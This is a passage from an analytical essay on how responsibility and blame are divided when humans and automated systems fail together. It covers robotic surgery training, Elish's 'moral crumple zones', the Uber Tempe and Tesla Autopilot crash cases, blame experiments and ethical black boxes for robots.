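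The senior surgeon's choice to keep the console is understandable, because beginners are slower and make more mistakes, and the surgeon is responsible for the patient. The resident's future patients also have an interest in the resident getting practice, but they are not there to object. Surgeons can therefore make the right choice for each of their own patients and still leave the hospital with too few trained successors. To avoid this, a hospital has to make somebody responsible for how much console time each resident gets.

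Only a minority of residents became competent, and they did it by bending the usual rules. *Shadow Learning* calls these practices by the same name as its title and describes three of them:

- Some specialised in robotic surgery very early, at the expense of their general training.
- Some practised away from patients. IEEE Spectrum's *Medical training in the robotics age leaves tomorrow's surgeons short on skills* (2022) mentions simulators and YouTube videos.
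- Some operated near the limit of their ability with little expert supervision. Urology residents, for example, sought out departments where the senior surgeons knew less about robots and were more willing to let them operate.

Hospitals neither punished nor forbade these practices, but the practices produced narrowly specialised surgeons and too few experts to meet demand. According to Medical Xpress (2018), the console time that successful trainees got also left less for their peers. Working with little supervision also carries an obvious risk for patients, although Beane's work does not measure how often it harmed them.

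Robotic surgery also changed what other staff had to notice. A surgeon at the console can't see most of the patient's body, and may not know that a robot arm has hit the patient's head unless someone mentions it. Scrub technicians, who prepare patients and pass instruments, can see the whole scene. Some residents asked the best technicians directly for advice, often without the senior surgeon's knowledge. These technicians took on some of the monitoring and teaching, but were mostly recognized for it informally.

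Training has changed somewhat since Beane's fieldwork. AUANews' *A call for improved standardization in urologic residency robotics curricula* reports case logs from 2021 to 2022 in which 90% of urology residents had been lead surgeon in 70 robotic cases. This is encouraging, although urology has more experience with robots than other specialties, and a log entry does not show how long the resident was at the controls. Urology still lacks a unified curriculum. Its guidelines require at least 20 robotic cases, including at least ten in which the resident has console time for a key part of the operation.

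At CU Anschutz, residents have trained first as bedside assistants, placing ports and exchanging instruments, and then practised on a console where mistakes have few consequences. This sequence teaches them what the surgeon cannot see from the console. But Beane argues that residents also need to struggle with real operations and recover from their mistakes, so practice sessions can solve only part of the problem.

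More automation would make the shortage of practice more serious. If a future robot that placed stitches itself failed, today's surgeons could draw on years of open surgery, like the former manual operators in Bainbridge's process plants. A surgeon who had spent most of her training watching a colleague at a console, and most of her career watching a robot, would have much less experience to draw on.

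### Design in configuration

The scrub technicians and pharmacy assistants were doing what Aanestad, in her research on keyhole surgery, called "design in configuration", the continuing work of making a system function. She studied a video network, not a robot, but the staff's work was much like fitting a robot into a ward.

In *Implementing Open Network Technologies in Complex Work Practices*, Aanestad and Hanseth (2000) studied a video link between two Norwegian hospitals. Aanestad spent about half her working time at one of them from mid-1998 to the end of 1999. She interviewed surgeons, nurses, technicians and students, and helped run the transmissions. This gave her an unusually close view of the work, but it also meant she was studying work she took part in.

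The project originally aimed to find an affordable picture quality for teaching surgeons through live operations. The staff soon also had to decide who could watch an operation, who would connect the cables, and what to do if the patient was late.

The operating team wanted control over the cameras. Somebody inside the theatre had to connect a cable and switch on the camera system before a transmission could begin, and a red "on air" light showed when it was running. At the team's request, the technicians later added a screen that showed who was watching, so that the surgeon would not have to ask.

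On one occasion, staff were preparing to broadcast an examination of a patient's bile and pancreatic ducts to several hospitals. The patient was an hour late, and the staff found they had no procedure for telling viewers about the delay. They phoned one hospital and then made a slide with the expected starting time, but several viewers had already left. When the patient arrived, the surgeon took on the job of explaining the broadcast and asking for consent.

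The surgeon gained an audience and had to get consent. *From operating theatre to operating studio*, a summary of the same project, adds that surgeons had to change how they taught to communicate with distant viewers. Nurses and technicians gained the work of connecting and switching on equipment, along with some authority over when outsiders could see into the room. None of these duties was part of choosing a picture quality. The cameras pointed at the surgeon, and Suchman observes that the nurses' work became more central to the arrangement while remaining at the edge of the picture.

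The staff could find out what the equipment needed to do only through real use, but patient safety required it to work reliably before anyone used it in an operation. The project therefore started with lectures, where a failure did little harm, and then moved on to surgery. A hospital could introduce a delivery robot in the same way by having it carry linen for a few months before it carries medicines.

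In Suchman's account of Aanestad's research, each change to the arrangement required others, and adding equipment made everyone more dependent on everyone else. Similarly, a feed belt in the pharmacies shortened the assistants' waits but also led to a new error and closer supervision. The surgical team could respond to such changes in ways the pharmacy assistants could not. The team got a switch and a screen because surgeons could refuse to let the cameras in, whereas the assistants could not refuse to load the robot and did not get the password.

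Care robots also depend on people to adapt the surroundings to them, as Lipp saw in the apartment test. To work out how much time a robot saves by fetching water, a care home manager would need to subtract the time somebody spends clearing its path.

### Can anyone distribute responsibility in advance?

If staff keep redesigning a system after it arrives, it may seem pointless to settle their responsibilities beforehand. A sociologist and a child psychiatrist, Kropp and Renner (2026), in *Automation, Co-Agency, and Distributed Responsibility*, come close to this conclusion. Their argument has roughly four premises:

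1. What people can do depends on other people, devices and rules. People and machines therefore produce actions together, which Kropp and Renner call co-agency.
2. The parts of such a network keep changing one another, and some of its goals emerge only in use.
3. Acting responsibly requires knowledge, control and resources, and no participant has enough of these to answer for the whole network.
4. Responsibility is a judgement that people make about one another in a particular context, not a fixed property of a person.

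They conclude that responsibility arises within the network, and that it is therefore ineffective to assign it to individual components or to decide in advance how it is divided among people, organisations and technology.

One example is a sensor wristband for a boy called Noah, who has obsessive-compulsive disorder and washes his hands until they are inflamed. The wristband measures his heart rate and how well his skin conducts electricity. When his stress seems to be rising, it gently signals him to use the techniques he has learned in therapy. Noah's story combines observations from two research projects, so it illustrates the argument but does not test it as a field study would. Unlike a robot, the wristband has no arms or wheels that could injure someone, but a false signal could still do harm.

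The example shows well how unexpected problems arise. The family might learn from the signals which situations upset Noah and start avoiding them. His therapists would not want them to avoid these situations, because doing so would strengthen his fears and restrict his life. The engineers could have built the wristband perfectly, and the parents would be acting out of kindness. It would be hard to say beforehand how much of the blame each should bear.

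But a duty is different from a share of blame. Before Noah puts on the wristband, someone can have a duty to check that its settings suit children, for whom there is still little comparison data. A therapist can have a duty to ask each week whether the family has stopped going out. Both people need to be able to do their part and know whom to tell if something is wrong, but they don't need to understand or control the whole network.

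Kropp and Renner give some of the best reasons for naming the people responsible. They point out that the wristband can't detect its own technical faults, so a person has to look for them. They also warn that therapists, technicians and families may each assume that somebody else will take responsibility, the same danger as in the Carlisle flood plan. If nobody is named until the network has settled, each of them could leave the wristband's faults for somebody else to find.

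Kropp and Renner are not against planning. Their seven guidelines include building systems that people can revise, paying attention to side effects, and continuing to check the data and models. They also want developers to map the interactions in detail and match people's accountability to what they control. All of this is sensible, but an instruction to validate the data continuously does little until the organisation assigns it to someone, which means distributing a responsibility in advance.

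The third premise therefore supports a narrower conclusion than theirs, which is that no advance distribution of responsibility can be complete and organisations should expect to renegotiate it. A partial distribution may still be useful. For example, a nurse with a named duty to check labels might catch a mistake that nobody had foreseen, including one caused by a machine the hospital bought after assigning the duty.

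Kropp and Renner also write that certain actors in the network always authorise the introduction of AI, and that "none of those actors is AI itself". They regard the organisation's decision to bring a system into existing responsibilities as the decisive moment. The decision is usually collective, but somebody can still record who took part and what they knew. An investigator can therefore start from that decision, even though everything in the network influences everything else.

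The people who authorise a system can also remain responsible for changes to it. The American College of Healthcare Executives describes a health care organisation with 16 robots in six departments, all doing non-clinical work such as cleaning and delivering food. Steering groups with members from ten departments draw up guidelines, review changes and endorse recommendations. They include representatives of the robots' users and specialists in technology and risk. The groups can't predict every problem, but staff know to bring problems to them.

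At Duke and Princess, nobody could have planned for the specific error that came with the new feed belt, but the hospital could have decided beforehand who would investigate errors, who could change the robot's priorities, and that an assistant would be present when they did. It could also have scheduled a review for the end of the first month, when the assistants would have known about the jams, the queues and the missing password and could have reported them.

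## Who gets the blame when a human and a robot fail together

After a serious accident, outsiders such as reporters, police officers, investigators and jurors mostly decide who was responsible. They may know little about how the organisation divided the work, but they can easily find out who was at the controls. Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that this person often gets more blame than their control over the machine justifies.

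A moral crumple zone is a role in an automated system in which a person is blamed for failures they had little power to prevent. The term refers to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. Here the person protects the machine, because the technology still looks sound if the failure is blamed on the operator.

### Two accidents blamed on operators

In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania, partly melted down. Maintenance workers trying to clear a clogged pipe had accidentally stopped the flow of water, and the automatic system shut the reactor down. A relief valve opened as planned but then jammed, and cooling water drained away. According to Elish, the control room had no direct indicator of the water level. The operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full, so they concluded there was too much water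 and shut off the backup pumps.

Within two weeks, the *Los Angeles Times* ran a front-page headline blaming the accident mainly on human error. A presidential commission later found systemic problems and called for better control rooms, but also wrote that the accident would have been minor without human failures. Elish accepts that the operators made things worse. But managers had kept the reactor running for weeks despite the clogging, and designers had chosen what the control room would display, so the operators did not control the information they needed to use the pumps properly.

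The crash of Air France Flight 447, which killed all 228 people on board in 2009, involved a much more automated machine. Ice blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, so the autopilot disconnected and the pilots lost the protections that normally prevent a stall. One of them pulled the nose up, although recovering from a stall requires pushing it down. The plane's angle became so extreme that the computer rejected the readings as invalid and the stall warning stopped. Whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid again and the warning came back.

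American news coverage focused more on the pilots than on the sensors, which Airbus had already begun to replace on other planes of this model. Elish traces part of the problem to American certification rules, under which an autopilot counts as working correctly as long as it gives the pilot a set amount of time to take over. If a crash results from a bad handover, the autopilot has not malfunctioned under these rules, and the pilot is the only part of the system left to blame.

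This is a harder case for Elish than Three Mile Island. The pilots had more than four minutes to recover, and she accepts that they had enough information to do so. She argues that years of mostly monitoring had left the two junior pilots badly prepared, which fits Bainbridge's account of how skills fade. She also accepts that automation has made flying much safer overall, so her complaint is about who answers for the remaining accidents.

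### Scapegoats and responsibility gaps

People usually choose whom to scapegoat, but a moral crumple zone can form without anyone intending it, because the operator's position, the certification rules and the news coverage all direct attention to the operator. Replacing the operator would not help, since the next one would be in the same position.

A moral crumple zone also differs from a responsibility gap, in which nobody can fairly be held responsible. At Three Mile Island, people did take the blame, and managers and designers could fairly have shared it. But the two problems can occur together. If nobody deserves blame for a robot's late delivery but the public wants someone to blame, the night pharmacist may be blamed anyway.

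The Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave patients massive overdoses, is Elish's example of an automated system that did not produce a crumple zone. Newspapers blamed the computer, even though operators had pressed the buttons. The accidents became public almost two years after the first overdose, and by then months of investigation had traced the fault to the manufacturer. The machine had also clearly failed to work as its designers intended. Operators seem more likely to be blamed when an accident becomes public immediately and the machine has worked as intended.

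### Tempe, 18 March 2018

One of Uber's test cars hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, at about 10 p.m. Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver, was alone in the car. The table is based on the data and video in NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

| Seconds before impact | Software | Safety driver |
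|---|---|---|
| 6 | Has not yet detected Herzberg | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Detects an object and classifies it as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "vehicle" and "other" | Still looking down |
| 2.6 | Classifies the object as a bicycle outside the car's path | Still looking down |
| 1.5 | Returns to "other" and plans to steer around it | Still looking down |
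| 1.2 | Registers a bicycle in the car's path, too late to steer around it, and holds back braking for one second | Looks up about 0.2 seconds later |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alarm and plans to slow down gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages when the driver takes over | Turns the steering wheel |

The car was travelling at 39 mph when it hit Herzberg, and Vasquez braked 0.7 seconds later.

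The software never identified Herzberg as a pedestrian. Every time it changed its classification of her, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was steadily crossing the road. It also did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber's training did prepare safety drivers for such pedestrians, and drivers told investigators that they encountered them routinely.

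Uber had added the one-second delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The delay gave the software time to check the hazard and the driver time to take over, but the car did not alert the driver when the delay began. After the delay, the car braked firmly only if this could still prevent the collision. Otherwise, it sounded an alarm, slowed gradually and relied on the driver to do more. Vasquez got this alarm a fifth of a second before the impact.

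Vasquez had been streaming a television show throughout the trip. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking down, once for 26.5 seconds straight. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash, but its log showed no activity. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start reacting in time to prevent the crash. Drivers in takeover experiments need about that long on average, but many of them were free to do something else until the car alerted them, while Vasquez's job was to watch the road.

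The company had also removed or left out several protections:

- Volvo had fitted the car with automatic emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Volvo and Uber thought that the two systems' radars would interfere with each other. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed perfect sensors, this braking avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations and cut the impact speed to under 10 mph in the other three.
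- About five months before the crash, Uber went from two people in each car to one, which let it run more cars. The second person had recorded unusual events, and could also have noticed a hazard or a colleague watching television.
- Managers rarely checked the video of their drivers. Even so, they had caught 18 drivers breaking the phone rules in less than a year.
- The division had no safety department, and its head of operations also acted as safety manager, without experience in that field.

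Uber later put a second person back in its test cars, installed cameras that detect inattention, and changed its radar frequency so that Volvo's braking system could stay on. The speed of these changes suggests that they were feasible before the death, though the need for them is easier to see in hindsight.

The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. The contributing factors it listed were Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision, Arizona's weak oversight, and Herzberg's crossing while impaired by drugs. The board does not assign blame, and American law bars its reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages. But people can easily read the distinction between a cause and a contributing factor as a ranking of guilt.

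The criminal case was narrower. Elish recounts that within days of the crash, the Tempe police chief told a reporter that Uber was probably not at fault and that the driver could be charged. Prosecutors announced in 2019 that they had found no basis for charging the company, and in September 2020 they charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, according to Newsday (2023). *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels* adds that the offence could become a misdemeanour if she completed her probation, and that Uber had quickly settled with Herzberg's family.

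### Benavides v. Tesla

In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S through Key Largo, Florida, using the Autopilot driver-assistance system. He dropped his phone and bent to look for it. The car went through a junction at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV and the two people standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and injuring Dillon Angulo. Autopilot is a Level 2 system, so McGee was supposed to watch the road throughout. He was also pressing the accelerator, which overrode the system's control of speed.

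Tesla had usually responded to such lawsuits by blaming the driver. According to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*, this defense had worked in the first trial over a fatal Autopilot crash, in which the driver had been drinking. The Florida case was the first in which the victim was a third party, and it is harder to argue that someone standing beside a road accepted the risk.

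In August 2025, the jury found Tesla 33% responsible and the driver, McGee, 67%. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) lists the damages against Tesla as $19.5 million for Benavides's estate, $23.1 million for Angulo and $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter. Tesla had earlier rejected an offer to settle for $60 million, according to Electrek (2026).

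Tesla asked the judge to overturn the verdict, order a new trial or change the judgment. Judge Beth Bloom refused in February 2026, writing that the evidence "more than supported" the verdict, and Tesla appealed. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that in July the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the appeals court to throw out the judgment or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation. That limit would be about $128 million. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), a business lobby that supports Tesla, lists the appeal as pending.

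*Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) makes the best case for blaming only the driver. The plaintiffs had argued that the car should have limited where Autopilot would work, used a camera to check that the driver was paying attention, and braked automatically for hazards outside the lane. The Chamber replies that these features were not standard in 2019 and that no car on sale then would have prevented the crash. The Chamber adds that braking for objects beside the road could make cars stop for hazards that do not exist, and the car behind might then hit them. It also argues that companies may decide not to add any safety features if adding one obliges them to add several more.

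The point about false alarms is sound, since Uber held back braking for the same reason. The argument is weaker for driver monitoring. After a fatal Tesla crash in 2016, the NTSB recommended that six makers of Level 2 systems find better ways to detect inattentive drivers and alert them. It did not specify cameras, but the danger and the general remedy were public well before McGee dropped his phone.

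### Which outcome fits the concept?

Vasquez alone faced criminal punishment, although Uber's managers had decided how the car would brake, how many people would be in it and how often anyone would check on them. To that extent, the Tempe case looks like a moral crumple zone. But Elish's concept also requires the person to have had little power to prevent the harm. Vasquez could probably have prevented it by watching the road, while the operators at Three Mile Island had no similarly simple way to prevent their accident.

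Elish's argument therefore partly fits the Tempe crash. Uber had created a job in which anyone would have been blamed, but Vasquez, who was doing it that evening, had also done something seriously wrong. Elish published her article before the NTSB finished its investigation, and she gives the reports that Vasquez had been streaming video less weight than the final evidence supports.

The Tesla verdict is a poor example of a moral crumple zone. McGee could have prevented the crash by stopping before he looked for his phone, and the jury still assigned part of the fault to Tesla. If the appeals court overturns the verdict, McGee would bear all of the fault, but that alone would not make him a moral crumple zone, because he could still have prevented the crash.

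### Vasquez could have put the phone away

Someone might object that the concept excuses people who accept a safety job and then ignore it. Vasquez had completed three weeks of training and driven the route 73 times in autonomous mode, and the company had told its drivers not to use phones. She knew what the job was for, could foresee the danger and was free to act otherwise, so she meets the usual conditions for blame.

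Research on attention offers her only a partial defence. The NTSB described her long distraction as a typical effect of complacency, which helps explain why watching a show might have felt safe to her. Bainbridge's findings make it unfair to blame people much when their minds wander after half an hour, but they don't excuse a decision to start a video before leaving the garage.

*Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels* questions whether anyone could reasonably be expected to respond instantly. This is a good objection to the alarm, which gave Vasquez no useful time, but it is less convincing about her job as a whole, because Uber had asked her to watch the road continuously.

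The objection therefore succeeds against Vasquez, but it does not clear Uber, because the blame a company deserves should not depend on how badly its employee behaved. Suppose she had left her phone at home and had been daydreaming for those six seconds. The software would have behaved the same way, Volvo's braking would still have been off, and Herzberg would probably still have died. Most people would blame Vasquez much less, but they would have no reason to blame Uber less, since all its decisions would have been the same.

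One person's blame for a failure doesn't have to reduce another's, although a jury's percentages can make it look as if people are dividing a fixed amount. Vasquez can deserve blame for watching television, and Uber's managers can also deserve it for relying on one unsupervised person. The night pharmacist deserves very little, because the pharmacist had no choice like Vasquez's that would have made supervision possible.

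### What experiments on blame find

Studies of how people divide blame between humans and machines have produced results that seem to conflict. In *Who Should I Blame?* (2006), Kim and Hinds had people work with a robot and varied how autonomous it was and whether it explained its behaviour. When the robot was more autonomous, participants gave it more of the credit and the blame, and gave themselves and their fellow participants less of both. When it explained its behaviour, they blamed their fellow participants less but did not blame the robot any less.

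In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020), Awad and colleagues asked people about imagined crashes in which a human and a machine shared control of a car that killed a pedestrian. If only one had made an error, participants blamed that one more, whether human or machine. If both had made errors, participants blamed the machine less. Awad and colleagues worried that juries would therefore be too lenient towards faulty automated cars.

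Liu and Du found the opposite bias in *Blame Attribution Asymmetry in Human–Automation Cooperation*. Their participants blamed the automation more for a crash it caused than they blamed a human for a similar crash the human caused.

Differences in study design may explain much of the conflict. Liu and Du compared crashes with a single cause, and people may be harsher on a machine's error than on a human's. In the cases with two errors, participants had to judge both parties to the same crash, and a human who should have stepped in was an obvious person to blame. The participants in Kim and Hinds's experiment had taken part in the task, so blaming an autonomous robot let them avoid blaming themselves. People reading a story about strangers have no need to do that.

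The Tempe and Key Largo crashes both resemble the experimental cases in which the human and the machine each made an error. The Florida jury put two-thirds of the fault on the driver, which fits the pattern that Awad and colleagues found, but its award of $200 million in punitive damages was not lenient toward the company. Jurors also hear weeks of evidence about a company's decisions, which the short stories used in experiments leave out. The experiments are probably a better guide to first reactions, such as those in the days after the Tempe crash, than to verdicts.

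### How records shape blame

Within days of the Tempe crash, television stations were repeatedly showing two videos from the car. One made Vasquez, the driver, look guilty because it showed her looking down and then gasping. Elish describes how coverage soon turned to her as the cause. The other showed a dark road from which Herzberg seemed to appear suddenly. NTSB investigators who visited the site at the same time of night found that people could see considerably further than the video suggested, which means the footage made the crash look harder to avoid than it was.

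The most detailed records were about the driver. Investigators could measure her glances to a tenth of a second, compare her account with the tablet's log and find out what she had been streaming. They knew much less about her managers, because Uber kept a record of a video check only when it revealed a violation, so it could not document how often the checks took place. Volvo's own recorders stored 8 to 15 seconds of data around the impact, but nothing on how its emergency braking performed, because the braking was off.

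A company may also control the evidence about its own product. In the Florida case, Tesla said it did not have some of the crash data, but a specialist working for the plaintiffs later recovered it from a chip in the car, *The Washington Post* reported in 2025. Without that data, the jury would have known more about what McGee did than about what the car had detected.

Even a simple crash count can favour the machine. Between September 2016 and March 2018, Uber's test cars were in 37 other crashes and incidents while driving themselves, and in 25 of these another vehicle hit the test car from behind. Elish noticed a similar pattern in Google's test cars and suggests that human drivers may have misjudged cars that were slower or more cautious than they expected. This is speculation, and it cannot be tested with a form that records only which vehicle hit the other. Such a form will also tend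 to put the blame on the person behind.

Most robots that work among people have no equivalent of an aircraft's flight recorder. The RoboTIPS project, led by researchers in Oxford and Bristol, set out to develop one called the ethical black box, which Reinmund and colleagues are also exploring. Webb, Jirotka and colleagues explain in *Human-robot relationships and the development of responsible social robots* that, besides recording the robot's actions and surroundings, the box should eventually let the robot answer simple questions such as "why did you just do that?"

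Webb and colleagues think the box improves safety only as part of an investigation that compares its data with what witnesses and experts say. They warn against taking the robot's own explanation at face value. They therefore planned to stage incidents in which a robot malfunctions or misbehaves, then have witnesses take part in a mock investigation to reconstruct what happened and make recommendations. Their paper describes this plan but reports no results, so it cannot show whether the box leads investigators to fairer conclusions.

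Aviation suggests that a recorder is not enough to ensure that blame is divided fairly. Searchers recovered the black boxes from Air France Flight 447 in 2011, and the official report described problems with the sensors, the warnings and the training, but many news stories still led with the pilots. A cockpit recorder also captures pilots' actions in far more detail than the decisions managers made months earlier.

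A black box on the hospital's delivery robot could have the same weakness. In the misdelivery case, it would record the nurse's badge opening the drawer at ward 5 and might record the technician's change of route. To be fair to both of them, the hospital would also need to record what the technician's screen showed, whether anyone had warned the ward, and when and why the manager extended badge access.
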